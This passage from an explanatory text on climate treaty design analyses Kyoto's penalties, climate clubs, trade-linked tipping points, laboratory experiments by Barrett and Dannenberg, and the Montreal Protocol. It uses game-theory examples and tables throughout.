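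The Antalya conference illustrated both the weakness of universal agreement and the attraction of smaller groups. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed final "pact", which made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035. Ostrom's approach favours this kind of voluntary coalition. But a country can easily join if electrification already saves it money, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how much extra abatement will follow.

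The American departure is a harder test. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in the 124 countries whose emissions grew, according to ABC News. The other major economies still cut their emissions that year, or at least slowed the growth in them, which is encouraging for anyone who feared that one exit would bring down the rest. The modest treaty in the running example would respond similarly. If one of its 20 members left, each of the others would reduce its abatement by only about 0.1, so the treaty would survive and the reaction would barely affect the country that left.

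## When do penalties and trade sanctions work?

The Paris Agreement has no penalty for leaving, so the United States was free to withdraw. A treaty can instead penalise free riding, but the penalty will change a country's behaviour only if it is larger than what the country gains by free riding, the other countries are willing to impose it when the country free rides, and the country cannot escape it by leaving the treaty.

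It is hard to meet all of these at once. Barrett points out that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. In the running example, suppose one of the 20 countries cuts its abatement from 20 to 1 and the other 19 respond by halving theirs. The free rider's payoff falls from 380.5 to 190.5, which is less than the 200 it would get by complying, so the punishment is severe enough. But each of the other 19 also loses 40, so together they lose 760 to make the free rider lose 190.

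### Kyoto's penalties

In 2001 negotiators agreed on penalties for countries that exceeded their Kyoto limits in 2008 to 2012. *The Price of Non-compliance with the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi and Kallbekken, 2004) describes three of them. A country's allowance for the next period, 2013 to 2017, would shrink by 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess emissions. The country would have to draw up a plan for returning to compliance. It would also lose the right to sell emission permits until an enforcement committee restored it.

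The extra 30 per cent works like interest on a loan. A country that emits 100 tonnes too many has to make up 130 tonnes about five years later, which amounts to 5.4 per cent a year. A government that discounts the future more heavily than that, or expects abatement to become cheaper, would do better to wait. If it missed its next limit too, the debt would presumably grow to 169 tonnes and move to the third period. The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, cites the economists Nentjes and Klaassen's point that a country could postpone repayment forever.

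Barrett's main objection is that the penalty was self-inflicted, because only the country that had exceeded its limit could carry it out, by abating more. That country could also cancel the penalty in advance when negotiating its limit for the next period. Each country had to agree to its own limit, so one that owed 130 tonnes could refuse to sign unless its new limit was 130 tonnes higher. The penalty was also not legally binding. Making it binding required an amendment ratified by three-quarters of the parties, and the amendment would have bound only those that ratified it. By 2008 the parties had adopted no such amendment.

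Canada was already far above its limit in 2005 and stood to lose a lot from the penalty. If its emissions had stayed that far above the limit through 2012 and it had bought no permits, the penalty would have reduced its next allowance by about 41 per cent of its 1990 emissions. With an unchanged limit, the remaining allowance would have covered less than half of what it was emitting. But any party could leave on 12 months' notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, just before the first period ended. Its government had given up on the target years earlier, so the penalty was probably not the only reason for leaving, but it made staying less attractive.

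The political scientist David Victor (2000) observed in *Enforcing International Law* that negotiators usually set commitments first and leave enforcement until later. By then, he warned, countries that fear strong enforcement will agree only to a weak version. Kyoto's negotiators followed this order, agreeing on limits in 1997 and penalties in 2001.

### Would the others have suspended permit sales?

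Suspending a country's permit sales was the only Kyoto penalty that other countries could impose themselves. Hovi and Kallbekken used an economic model to estimate who would bear the cost. In each of their scenarios, one country exceeds its emissions limit by 3 per cent and the others do not expect the punishment. Without punishment, a permit costs $9.56 per tonne of carbon.

| Country punished | Permit price | Its own loss of welfare | Norway's loss of welfare |
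|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $59.41 | 1.444% | 0.812% |
| Japan | $10.29 | 0.010% | 0.013% |
| Canada | $9.87 | 0.016% | 0.006% |
| Norway | $9.59 | 0.006% | 0.006% |

Norway would lose far more if Russia were punished than if Norway itself were. Norway buys permits, and in the model Russia sells nearly all of them. Norway also exports oil and gas, and customers buy less of both when permits are expensive. If Russia were punished, the complying permit buyers would together lose about $10.9 billion, more than four times as much as Russia. If they expected the punishment, they could save permits from the first period, but they would still lose about twice as much as Russia. Hungary, which sells permits, would gain.

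These results come from a model with perfectly competitive markets, and the exact sums matter less than the pattern. The punishment would hurt many of the countries that would have to approve it. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol*, by Hagem, Kallbekken and colleagues, therefore examines how strategic considerations might affect the committee's votes. Punishing a large permit buyer would also raise the price, because the rules suspended only sales and the buyer would need even more permits. This happens in the table when Japan is punished. Barrett instead expects the price to fall in that case and sellers to object.

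Victor suggested making buyers liable instead. If a seller exceeded its limit, the permits it had sold would lose their value. Buyers would then pay less for permits from countries they did not trust, which would penalize likely cheats without a committee vote. This design is cleverer, but a country could still avoid the penalty by staying out of the treaty.

### Deposits

A treaty could also collect the penalty in advance. *The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (Druzin, 2016) proposes that governments pay a deposit into an international fund and forfeit it if they break their commitments. Under Kyoto, countries had to impose the penalty on themselves. A deposit removes this problem because the fund already holds the money. If countries also forfeit the deposit when they withdraw, they cannot avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty.

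The deposit would have to be very large to support deep cuts. In the running example, a country that breaks its promise to abate 20 gains 180.5 in every period if the others keep theirs. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains have a present value of 1,805, or about nine periods of the full payoff from cooperation. Paying interest on deposits would make them cheaper to hold, but few finance ministries would hand over such a sum, and someone would still have to rule that a country had forfeited it.

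Druzin emphasizes the signal that a deposit sends more than the threat of losing it. On this view, countries overuse a shared resource because they cannot trust one another to hold back, and deposits would create that trust. Trust would help in a coordination game, but in a prisoners' dilemma a country that fully trusts the others still does best by free riding. Deposits could improve compliance, but they give countries no reason to join, because a country does better by staying out and paying no deposit.

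### Why trade is easier to enforce

The steel dispute of 2002 and 2003 met all three conditions, and the threat of EU tariffs made the United States lift its own. The EU's tariffs would have hurt President Bush politically, and the EU was willing to impose them. The United States could have escaped them only by leaving the World Trade Organization, which would have risked its access to every other member's market.

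Barrett and Dannenberg explain why trade agreements are suited to enforcement by retaliation. A trade agreement among 20 countries covers 190 pairs of countries, and each pair faces a prisoners' dilemma over whether to tax each other's goods. If one country breaks its promise to another, the other can retaliate against that country alone and keep trading freely with the remaining 18. The retaliating country may also gain, because a large importer can use a moderate tariff to push down the price that foreign sellers receive.

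A country cannot target its abatement at particular countries in the same way, so several economists have proposed using trade to enforce climate agreements.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known proposal is *Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which each could reach with a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members, whether or not the goods cause much pollution. Very poor countries would be exempt until their incomes rose.

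This design has two advantages over Kyoto's. The tariff falls on outsiders, so a country can't escape it by leaving. In Nordhaus's model, members also gain from imposing the tariff, which makes the threat credible.

Nordhaus estimated who would join, using a model of 15 countries and regions based on 2011 data. If the minimum price were $25 and all the other high-income countries had joined, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club without a tariff. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, because it would avoid $15.6 billion in losses from other members' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from countries still outside. The gain from taxing imports shrinks as the club grows, which weakens the incentive to join. If every other country and region had joined and the tariff were 2 per cent, staying out would cost the United States about $10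 billion a year, only slightly more than the net cost of the extra abatement.

Nordhaus tested four carbon prices, each with 11 tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent:

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff needed for all or nearly all of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | some regions stay out even at 10% |

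No region joins without a tariff. At moderate prices, a small tariff brings in nearly every region at very little cost to trade. With a $50 price and a 6 per cent tariff, only two regions stay out. The world gains $228 billion a year and loses $0.7 billion through distorted trade.

The club does much worse when its target carbon price is too high. At $100, most countries would rather pay the tariff than pay for abatement. A club with few members accounts for little of an outsider's trade, so the tariff hurts less and even fewer countries join. At medium tariffs, the global average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. Barrett's three requirements of joining, complying and cutting deeply therefore still conflict, though the club can achieve much more than a treaty without sanctions before they do. Abatement has become cheaper since 2011, which should help the club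 make deeper cuts than Nordhaus estimated.

Countries with carbon-intensive economies are the most reluctant to join. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the 40 combinations with a tariff, the EU in 83 per cent, the United States in 70 per cent, China in 63 per cent, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa often ends up worse off than without a club, because it must either pay for expensive abatement or face the tariffs.

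### Retaliation and legitimacy

Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate. To prevent retaliation, governments would change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and prohibit tariffs in response. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would obey this prohibition. A country refrains from taxing its partners' goods because it expects them not to tax its own, and once the club taxes its exports, it has no reason not to tax the club's goods in return.

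Barrett also objects that trade sanctions may lack legitimacy, because someone has to decide how much each country should abate and how severely to punish those that refuse. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry, because they wanted the matter to stay with the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. Countries like South Africa could fairly ask why rich importers should set the terms. If the targeted countries think the tariffs enforce an unfair agreement, they may respond with a trade war. The club would also have to apply its tariffs to members that broke the rules, since otherwise a country could avoid the tariffs by joining and then doing nothing.

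Barrett and Dannenberg analyzed how retaliation changes countries' incentives to join an agreement whose members contribute to a public good, trade freely with one another and tax imports from everyone else. If outsiders cannot retaliate, there are four possible outcomes, depending on the payoffs: joining is best for a country whatever the others do, staying out is best whatever the others do, some countries join while others stay out, or the countries are in a coordination game, where each does best to join only if enough others do.

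If outsiders can retaliate, only the prisoners' dilemma and the coordination game remain. Let t be what a country gains from free trade with one partner, compared with a tariff war, and let f be what it gains by not contributing to the public good. With N countries, linking the two issues creates a coordination game only if

t(N − 1) > f

If the trade threat is too weak, the prisoners' dilemma remains. Even if the threat is strong enough, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody joins. Staying out is also the safer choice, because a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join does better by staying out.

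### Testing the link in the laboratory

To see whether people would reach the better equilibrium, Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment with 600 students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five, and the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute or a black card not to. Free riding was worth 3 tokens. Free trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens in some groups and 1 in others, so the condition for a coordination game held in both. These were the payoffs once a group had linked the two issues:

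| Other players who contribute | Large trade gains: contribute | Large trade gains: don't | Small trade gains: contribute | Small trade gains: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

A player with large gains from trade wants to contribute once three of the four others do, while a player with small gains wants to contribute only if all four do. If a group did not link trade to the public good, its players kept the full gains from trade and faced an ordinary prisoners' dilemma over contributing.

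Every group first played five rounds of the unlinked game. Before each of the next four sets of five rounds, the players voted on whether to link the issues. Under the unilateral rule, one vote was enough to link. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes when trade gains were large and four when they were small. Those who had voted for it then had to contribute in all five rounds, as parties to a treaty would.

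| Trade gains and voting rule | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups, last five rounds | Average payoff in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 |
| Large, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 |
| Small, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 |
| Small, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 |

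Under the unilateral rule, which let a single player force the link, groups tried linking sooner but often failed to coordinate. The failures were worst when trade gains were small. All 20 groups with small gains linked after the first vote, and their average payoff fell from 11.3 to 10.8 because many players lost trade without gaining much of the public good. After 15 of the 18 failures under the unilateral rule, groups did not recover and either kept linking and failing or gave up on the link.

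Under the multilateral rule, groups took longer to try linking but nearly always succeeded when they did. Overall, payoffs were higher under this rule when trade gains were small, and not significantly different when trade gains were large. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under it in both cases.

The obligation to contribute seems to have mattered more than the size of the majority. In two further sets of groups, linking needed the same number of votes, but those who voted for it did not have to contribute. These groups did no better than those under the unilateral rule. This result counts in favour of a negotiated treaty over tariffs that one country or bloc announces on its own.

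The experiment was in some respects more favorable to linkage than the real world is, because the players were identical and the payoffs always made a coordination game possible. Barrett and Dannenberg leave open whether actual gains from trade are large enough, compared with the gains from free riding on climate change, to meet their condition.

### Charges that offset leakage

Governments can also tax imports just to prevent trade leakage, without trying to force other countries into a treaty. A border charge does this by making importers pay the domestic carbon price on the emissions from making their goods. In the version Barrett describes, exporters also get a rebate. Free riding would remain, because a country could still avoid cutting most of its emissions.

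The two kinds of tariff need different designs. A coercive tariff can be crude, since it is supposed to hurt and, ideally, never has to be used. A charge to offset leakage has to be based on the emissions from making each product, which are hard to measure. Making two identical steel beams in the same country may produce very different emissions, depending on where each mill gets its electricity.

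The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is a charge of this second kind. It has been fully in force since January 2026 and is replacing the free emission permits that protected European industry from competitors with lower carbon costs (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026). It covers imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The charge applies to countries whether or not they are in the Paris Agreement, so joining the agreement doesn't exempt them.

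The charge may still influence foreign governments. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives the charge's purpose as preventing leakage and promoting "global decarbonisation". Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the carbon price is €80 a tonne in the EU and €20 in the exporting country. The producer pays €40 at home and the importer pays €120 to the EU. If the exporting country raises its price to €80, its treasury collects the whole €160. But a domestic carbon price usually also applies to steel that isn't exported to the EU, so a government may decide that the extra revenue isn't worth the cost to its industry.

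The evidence that governments have changed their policies because of the charge is still thin. Turkey is the most suggestive case. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission set rules for deducting foreign carbon prices and included Turkey's emissions trading system. This gives Turkey a reason to keep and strengthen its system, but it doesn't show that the EU's charge led Turkey to create it. *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that both countries will apply the charge at their own borders from January 2027. Their adoption of the charge is weak evidence of outside pressure, because both already belonged to the EU's carbon market.

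In earlier modelling studies cited by Nordhaus, carbon-based import duties did little to reduce emissions or persuade countries to join an agreement, mainly because most emissions do not come from making exports. Coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. Nordhaus therefore prefers a tariff on all imports from countries outside the agreement.

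The EU is extending its charge, though not that far. On 1 December 2026 its governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products further down the supply chain from January 2028. The deal, which they still have to adopt formally, includes an "emergency brake" for price spikes (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). The brake suggests that European governments worry about what the charge will cost their own buyers, and a coercive tariff on all imports would create the same problem for a wider range of goods.

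## How can a treaty make joining the better choice for each country?

Countries could avoid Kyoto's penalties by leaving, and a tariff on outsiders works only while members are willing to bear its costs. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), Barrett uses simple game-theory models to argue that states generally struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce cooperation, but find it fairly easy to coordinate. He writes that treaties often urge states to act in the common interest and sometimes press members to punish free riders, but only a few coordinate what states do.

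Negotiators should therefore look for a treaty under which each country wants to do what the others are doing. Some problems already have this form. Others start as prisoners' dilemmas, and negotiators have to turn them into coordination games by choosing carefully what the treaty regulates. Barrett accepts that the result may fall short of the ideal, but claims it nearly always works better than the alternatives.

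### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

A yes-or-no version of the 20-country example, in which each country either makes a fixed cut in pollution or makes none, shows how this can work. Joining the treaty obliges a country to make the cut, which costs it C = 10 and brings a benefit of B = 1 to every country, including itself. The countries therefore face a prisoners' dilemma, because making the cut leaves a country 9 worse off whatever the others do, although each would gain 10 if all of them made it.

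Now suppose that the treaty also stops trade between members and outsiders. Each country gains t = 1 from trade with every country on its own side. If k others have joined, a member gets

B(k + 1) − C + tk

and an outsider gets

Bk + t(N − 1 − k)

Joining is at least as good as staying out if

B − C + t(2k − N + 1) ≥ 0

This is the condition in Barrett and Dannenberg's model of trade linkage, written in simpler notation. With the numbers above, it becomes 2k − 28 ≥ 0, so the tipping point is 14 other countries.

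| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 19 |
| 5 | 1 | 19 |
| 10 | 11 | 19 |
| 14 | 19 | 19 |
| 15 | 21 | 19 |
| 19 | 29 | 19 |

An outsider always gets 19 because, with each new member, it gains 1 from cleaner air and loses 1 in trade. A member gains 2 from each new member, 1 from cleaner air and 1 from extra trade. There are two stable outcomes. If nobody joins, every country gets 19 and none wants to join alone. If everybody joins, every country gets 29 and none wants to leave.

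The tipping point depends on how valuable trade is. If each trading partner is worth 2 instead of 1, a country joins if at least 12 others do. If each is worth 0.5, it joins only if all 19 others do, and below about 0.47 the dilemma remains. Even if trade is extremely valuable, the tipping point never falls below ten, because a country that joins a minority gives up more trading partners than it gains, so a treaty of this kind cannot start with a few members and grow.

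In an earlier article, Barrett points out that trade restrictions may make joining resemble a coordination game, while supplying the public good still resembles a prisoners' dilemma. If all 20 countries joined and one secretly failed to make its cut, its payoff would be 38 instead of 29. The right to trade therefore has to depend on what a country does, because a country can sign the treaty without making its cut.

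### Getting enough countries to start

Countries that join early take a risk. The first gets −9 until others follow, and if they never do, it would have been far better off staying out. A minimum participation clause removes this risk by delaying the treaty's obligations until a stated number of countries have ratified it.

In the example, the clause should require 16 members. With 15, each member gets 19, no more than it would get without a treaty, but with 16, each gets 21 even if nobody else joins.

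If fewer than 16 countries ratify, the treaty doesn't take effect, and every country still gets 19. If 16 ratify, each of the other four would get 19 by staying out and at least 23 by joining, so they join too, and every country gets 29. A country therefore cannot lose by ratifying, and it gains if its ratification brings the treaty into force.

Barrett (2022) uses the same sequence for a treaty on switching to a new technology. Countries first decide whether to take part, the parties then decide together whether to switch, and the outsiders choose last. The parties switch only if there are enough of them to make the outsiders want to follow.

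The required number of members can be set too low or too high. If the clause required only ten members, each of the ten would get 9, less than half of what it had before, and no outsider would want to join. Countries that foresaw this would refuse to ratify. If the clause required all 20, any one country could block the treaty, including an oil exporter that prefers no treaty. Negotiators will rarely know the exact tipping point. They would do well to set the number somewhat above their best estimate, because a treaty that takes effect with too few members hurts the countries that ratified it.

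A minimum participation clause is much less effective if the underlying problem is still a dilemma. Suppose there is no trade ban and the clause requires all 20 countries to join. If one refuses, the other 19 are supposed to give up, but each of them would still gain 9 by going ahead. They would be tempted to drop the clause, and the country that refused would then gain 19 without contributing anything. With the trade ban, a country that stays out while the others go ahead gets 19, but it would get 29 by joining, so it has no reason to refuse in the hope that they will drop the clause.

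Conditional promises have a poor record in climate negotiations. In 1992 the European Community proposed to tax carbon and energy if the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the idea. Before Kyoto, the Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others did too, but settled for 8 per cent. Kyoto's limits took effect only after a substantial number of countries had ratified, but Barrett found that this condition did little to change behaviour. In each case, a country that expected the others to cut their emissions still had no reason to cut its own.

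Even in a coordination game, the clause does not guarantee success. A government that expects fewer than 15 others to ratify may not bother, because it will think its own ratification makes no difference. But this obstacle is much easier to overcome than a dilemma, because a government loses nothing by deciding to ratify after all.

### Standards that become more useful as they spread

Negotiators can also create a tipping point without restricting trade. Some technologies have network effects, which means they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. An electric lorry is more useful for international haulage if the charging stations in neighbouring countries fit its plug. As a technology spreads, spare parts and trained mechanics become easier to find.

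A treaty can require its members to adopt a technology of this kind that also reduces pollution. The earlier formula still applies if t is now the value to each country of one more country using the same technology. With the same numbers, the tipping point is again 14 other countries. Beyond that point, a country that keeps the old technology is at a disadvantage because few others still use it, even if no country decides to punish it.

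By contrast, a treaty that only limits emissions lets each country choose how to meet its limit. This keeps costs down, but one country's cuts don't make cuts more attractive to others.

In his 2016 slides, *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett suggests negotiating coordination treaties alongside Paris, possibly on ocean shipping, aluminium manufacture, electric cars and electricity transmission. Such a treaty would work only if network effects cross borders and are large compared with the cost of switching. Shipping is a promising candidate because the same ships visit many countries. The case for electric cars is weaker, because a large country can build its own charging network and get most of the benefit whatever its neighbours do. It may need a domestic policy to get past the tipping point, but it doesn't need a treaty.

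Switching is harder because countries replace ships and power lines over decades, and those that switch first may have to use a small network for years. A treaty can commit others to follow, but early adopters are still worse off while they wait, and they have to trust that the others will not change their minds.

### Will negotiators choose the game that works?

Governments have to decide what kind of treaty to negotiate before they can benefit from a tipping point. This choice is difficult when the coordination game offers a smaller payoff than perfect cooperation would. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested this choice with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

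The students played in groups of five. In each round, every player chose whether to contribute to a public good. Before each of four sets of five rounds, the group voted on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game, and everyone could see how the others had voted. For 20 groups, full cooperation earned players the same in both games. For another 20, contributing cost 2 tokens more in the tipping game, just as a mandatory technology may cost more than the cheapest way of cutting pollution.

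| Other players who contribute | Dilemma: contribute | Dilemma: don't | Cheap tipping game: contribute | Costly tipping game: contribute | Either tipping game: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In the dilemma, a player always gets 3 more by not contributing. In the cheap tipping game, a player does better by contributing if at least two others do, and in the costly tipping game, if at least three others do. If everyone contributes in the costly game, each player gets 8, which is less than the ideal of 10 but more than the 5 each gets if nobody contributes.

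A player who simply compares payoffs might still prefer the dilemma, because it offers the highest possible ones. The costly tipping game also looks risky, because a player who expects two of the others to contribute gets 4 by contributing and 5 by holding back.

| Set of rounds | Groups choosing the cheap tipping game | Groups choosing the costly tipping game | Average payoff in the costly tipping game | Average payoff of groups that chose the dilemma instead |
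|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | – | 7.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 10% | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 100% | 20% | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 100% | 45% | 7.5 | 5.5 |

When the tipping game was cheap, 11 of the 20 groups chose it in the first vote and the other nine switched to it in the next. When it was costly, every group began with the dilemma and ten never switched. Contributions in the dilemma fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last. Groups that chose the costly tipping game contributed at least 90 per cent on average.

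Players seemed to switch only if they were disappointed with the dilemma and believed that the others would contribute in the tipping game. Groups that cooperated fairly well in the dilemma were less likely to leave it, so their early success probably cost them money. In groups that never tried the tipping game, 82 per cent of players said they would recommend the dilemma to newcomers. A typical player wished the newcomers a more cooperative group, apparently blaming the other players rather than the game.

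Barrett and Dannenberg could not rule out that the groups that switched were better at cooperating to begin with. But among players who had voted for the dilemma, those whose groups played it earned 5.6 on average in the last set of rounds, while those who were outvoted and played the tipping game earned 7.3.

In a further 20 groups, players had to try both the dilemma and the costly tipping game before they could vote. Five groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never chose it afterwards. The other 15 all chose it at least once. Groups failed to coordinate only when they had not voted first. Voting seems to have helped because it let players show that they meant to contribute, much as ratification can when a treaty needs a minimum number of members.

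Other experiments suggest that people learn to choose the better game more easily when it is safer. In a study by Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, described by Barrett and Dannenberg, players could vote for fines that made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did. About half initially voted against the fines, but when players could vote repeatedly, only two of 20 groups were still playing the dilemma at the end. It is harder to persuade people to choose a tipping game because they gain from it only if others contribute too.

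Governments know a treaty's payoffs less precisely than these players did, but the experiment gives a plausible reason why negotiators might keep returning to emission targets that have repeatedly disappointed them. If negotiators behave like the players, modest progress under the Paris Agreement could even make them less willing to try another approach.

### Is a trade ban a sanction under another name?

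Barrett's argument for coordination depends partly on treating a trade ban differently from a punishment. If members would prefer not to impose the ban, the treaty has no tipping point in practice.

Suppose that 19 of the 20 countries have joined and one has not. Under the ban, each member gets 27 and the outsider gets 19. If the members traded with the outsider anyway, each would get 28 and the outsider would get 38. So the members lose 19 in total from the ban, and the outsider also loses 19. This hurts the members much less than punishing a free rider with pollution, where the other countries lost four times as much as the free rider did. But the members would still gain a little by dropping the ban, at least until other countries noticed that they could leave too.

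Members may have more reason to impose a tariff than a complete ban, because in Barrett and Dannenberg's model each member gains by taxing the outsider's goods even if the outsider retaliates. But both sides would gain if they lifted their tariffs together, so the threat of a tariff is individually rational but not collectively rational. Barrett made the same criticism of the grim punishment in the repeated game.

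Trade leakage can remove this weakness. Suppose each member would gain 1 from trading with the outsider but lose 1.5 because the trade would move polluting production there. The members would then keep the ban even if they met to reconsider it. Barrett and Dannenberg expect leakage to make a small group of countries less willing to cut emissions without a trade link, but more willing to create one.

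A treaty's restriction on outsiders is most believable when it also protects members from harm. A port that turns away a leaky tanker is protecting its own coast. The credibility of a tariff on all of an outsider's goods, as in Nordhaus's climate club, depends much more on whether members profit from the tariff and resist making a deal with the outsider.

The tipping point also depends on whether outsiders retaliate. Suppose a country gets 1 from free trade with a partner and 0 from a tariff war. If only one side imposes a tariff, that side gets 1.2 and the other gets −0.5. In the 20-country example, the tipping point is then 14 other members if outsiders retaliate, but only four if they do not. A treaty that assumed outsiders would not retaliate and required only five or six members could fail badly if they did.

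### Is an inferior standard worth having?

Economists usually prefer a carbon price to a technology standard because it lets each firm find the cheapest way to cut its emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg agree that technology standards are rarely the most cost-effective choice, but Barrett argues that we should compare them with what countries would actually do under a carbon price, not with what they would do if someone could enforce it.

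Suppose the cut in pollution costs each country 10 under a carbon price but 13 under a standard, and each country using the same technology is still worth 1 to the others. The tipping point rises from 14 to 16 others, so the treaty needs at least 17 members to start. If all 20 adopt the standard, each gets 26. Each would get 29 if all made the cut in the cheapest way, and each gets 19 without a treaty, so the standard achieves 70 per cent of the possible gain.

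A carbon price with no trade link or network effect leaves countries in a dilemma. Barrett's limit for yes-or-no treaties like this one implies that at most 11 countries would take part. With 11 members, each member would gain 1 and each of the nine outsiders would gain 11, an average of 5.5 across all 20 countries. Under the standard, every country gains 7, so the average gain is higher even though the standard wastes money.

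This result depends on how much money the standard wastes. If the standard cost more than 14.5, the smaller carbon-price treaty would do better on average. That treaty might be hard to form, since every country would prefer to be one of the nine outsiders, but the example still shows that Barrett's "nearly always" needs checking case by case. The standard also has to deliver the same cut in pollution. If it replaced only part of the polluting equipment, it would bring smaller benefits for the same effort.

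Kyoto's designers gave priority to low costs. They put all the main greenhouse gases and sectors into one agreement and let countries trade emission permits, so that the cheapest cuts could come first. Barrett objects that the whole agreement can then be enforced only as well as the part that is hardest to enforce. He recommends separate but connected agreements for individual gases and sectors, each enforced in whatever way suits it best. For example, a treaty on aluminium could use trade restrictions without anyone having to work out a tariff for every other product.

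Splitting up the problem has drawbacks. Countries might pay for expensive emissions cuts in one sector while ignoring cheap ones in another. Some sectors may also have no useful tipping point. A country that burns coal for its own electricity may lose little when its neighbours stop. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that a piecemeal approach to climate change cannot achieve the ideal outcome, but think negotiators should still look for more opportunities of this kind.

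Standards can also trap countries in a poor technology, because the network effects that help a standard spread make it hard to replace. Suppose all 20 countries have adopted the standard, and then an alternative appears that is equally clean and costs 5 less. A country that switched alone would save 5 but lose the 19 it gains from using the same technology as the others. It would want to switch only if at least seven others did too.

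Negotiators can reduce this danger by regulating the result instead of the equipment. The ozone treaty limits certain chemicals but lets firms choose the substitutes. Where a treaty has to specify the equipment, it can let members revise the standard together, again setting a minimum number of participating countries to make the change safe. But firms that have invested in the old technology will resist, and governments may disagree about which replacement is best. Barrett's second-best argument is weakest when nobody knows which technology will turn out well. In the example, a standard that cost 20 instead of the expected 13 would leave the countries no better off than without the treaty.

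## What do the ozone and oil tanker treaties show?

Barrett's main examples of treaties that changed countries' payoffs are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the rules that required oil tankers to carry equipment to keep oil out of the sea. The ozone treaty cut off some trade with countries that had not joined, and the tanker rules let ports detain ships. Most observers count both as successes, but a well-designed treaty can also succeed because the problem was cheap to solve or because a powerful country wanted it solved.

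### How the Montreal Protocol works

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol limits how much of these chemicals each country may produce and consume. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments can calculate it from the records of a few factories and customs offices without measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators.

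The first limits were modest, but the parties have tightened them several times. These are the main obligations for rich countries:

| Agreement | What it required |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve consumption of five CFCs by 1998; freeze three halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000; control two more groups of chemicals |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; control the first generation of substitutes |
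| Kigali, 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 85 per cent by 2036 |

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the vote binds all of them. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment is unusual because it covers HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer. HFCs, which companies developed to replace CFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

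The original treaty needed at least 11 ratifications to take effect, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement in this minimum participation clause meant that the treaty could not bind only small users while the large ones stayed out. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten more years to meet each limit. The delay made joining cheaper for them, and the 0.3-kilogram ceiling limited how much production could move there in the meantime. The Kigali Amendment uses the same arrangement for HFCs. Most developing countries froze their HFC use in 2024 and have to cut it by 80 per cent by 2045, while India, several Gulf states and a few others freeze theirs in 2028.

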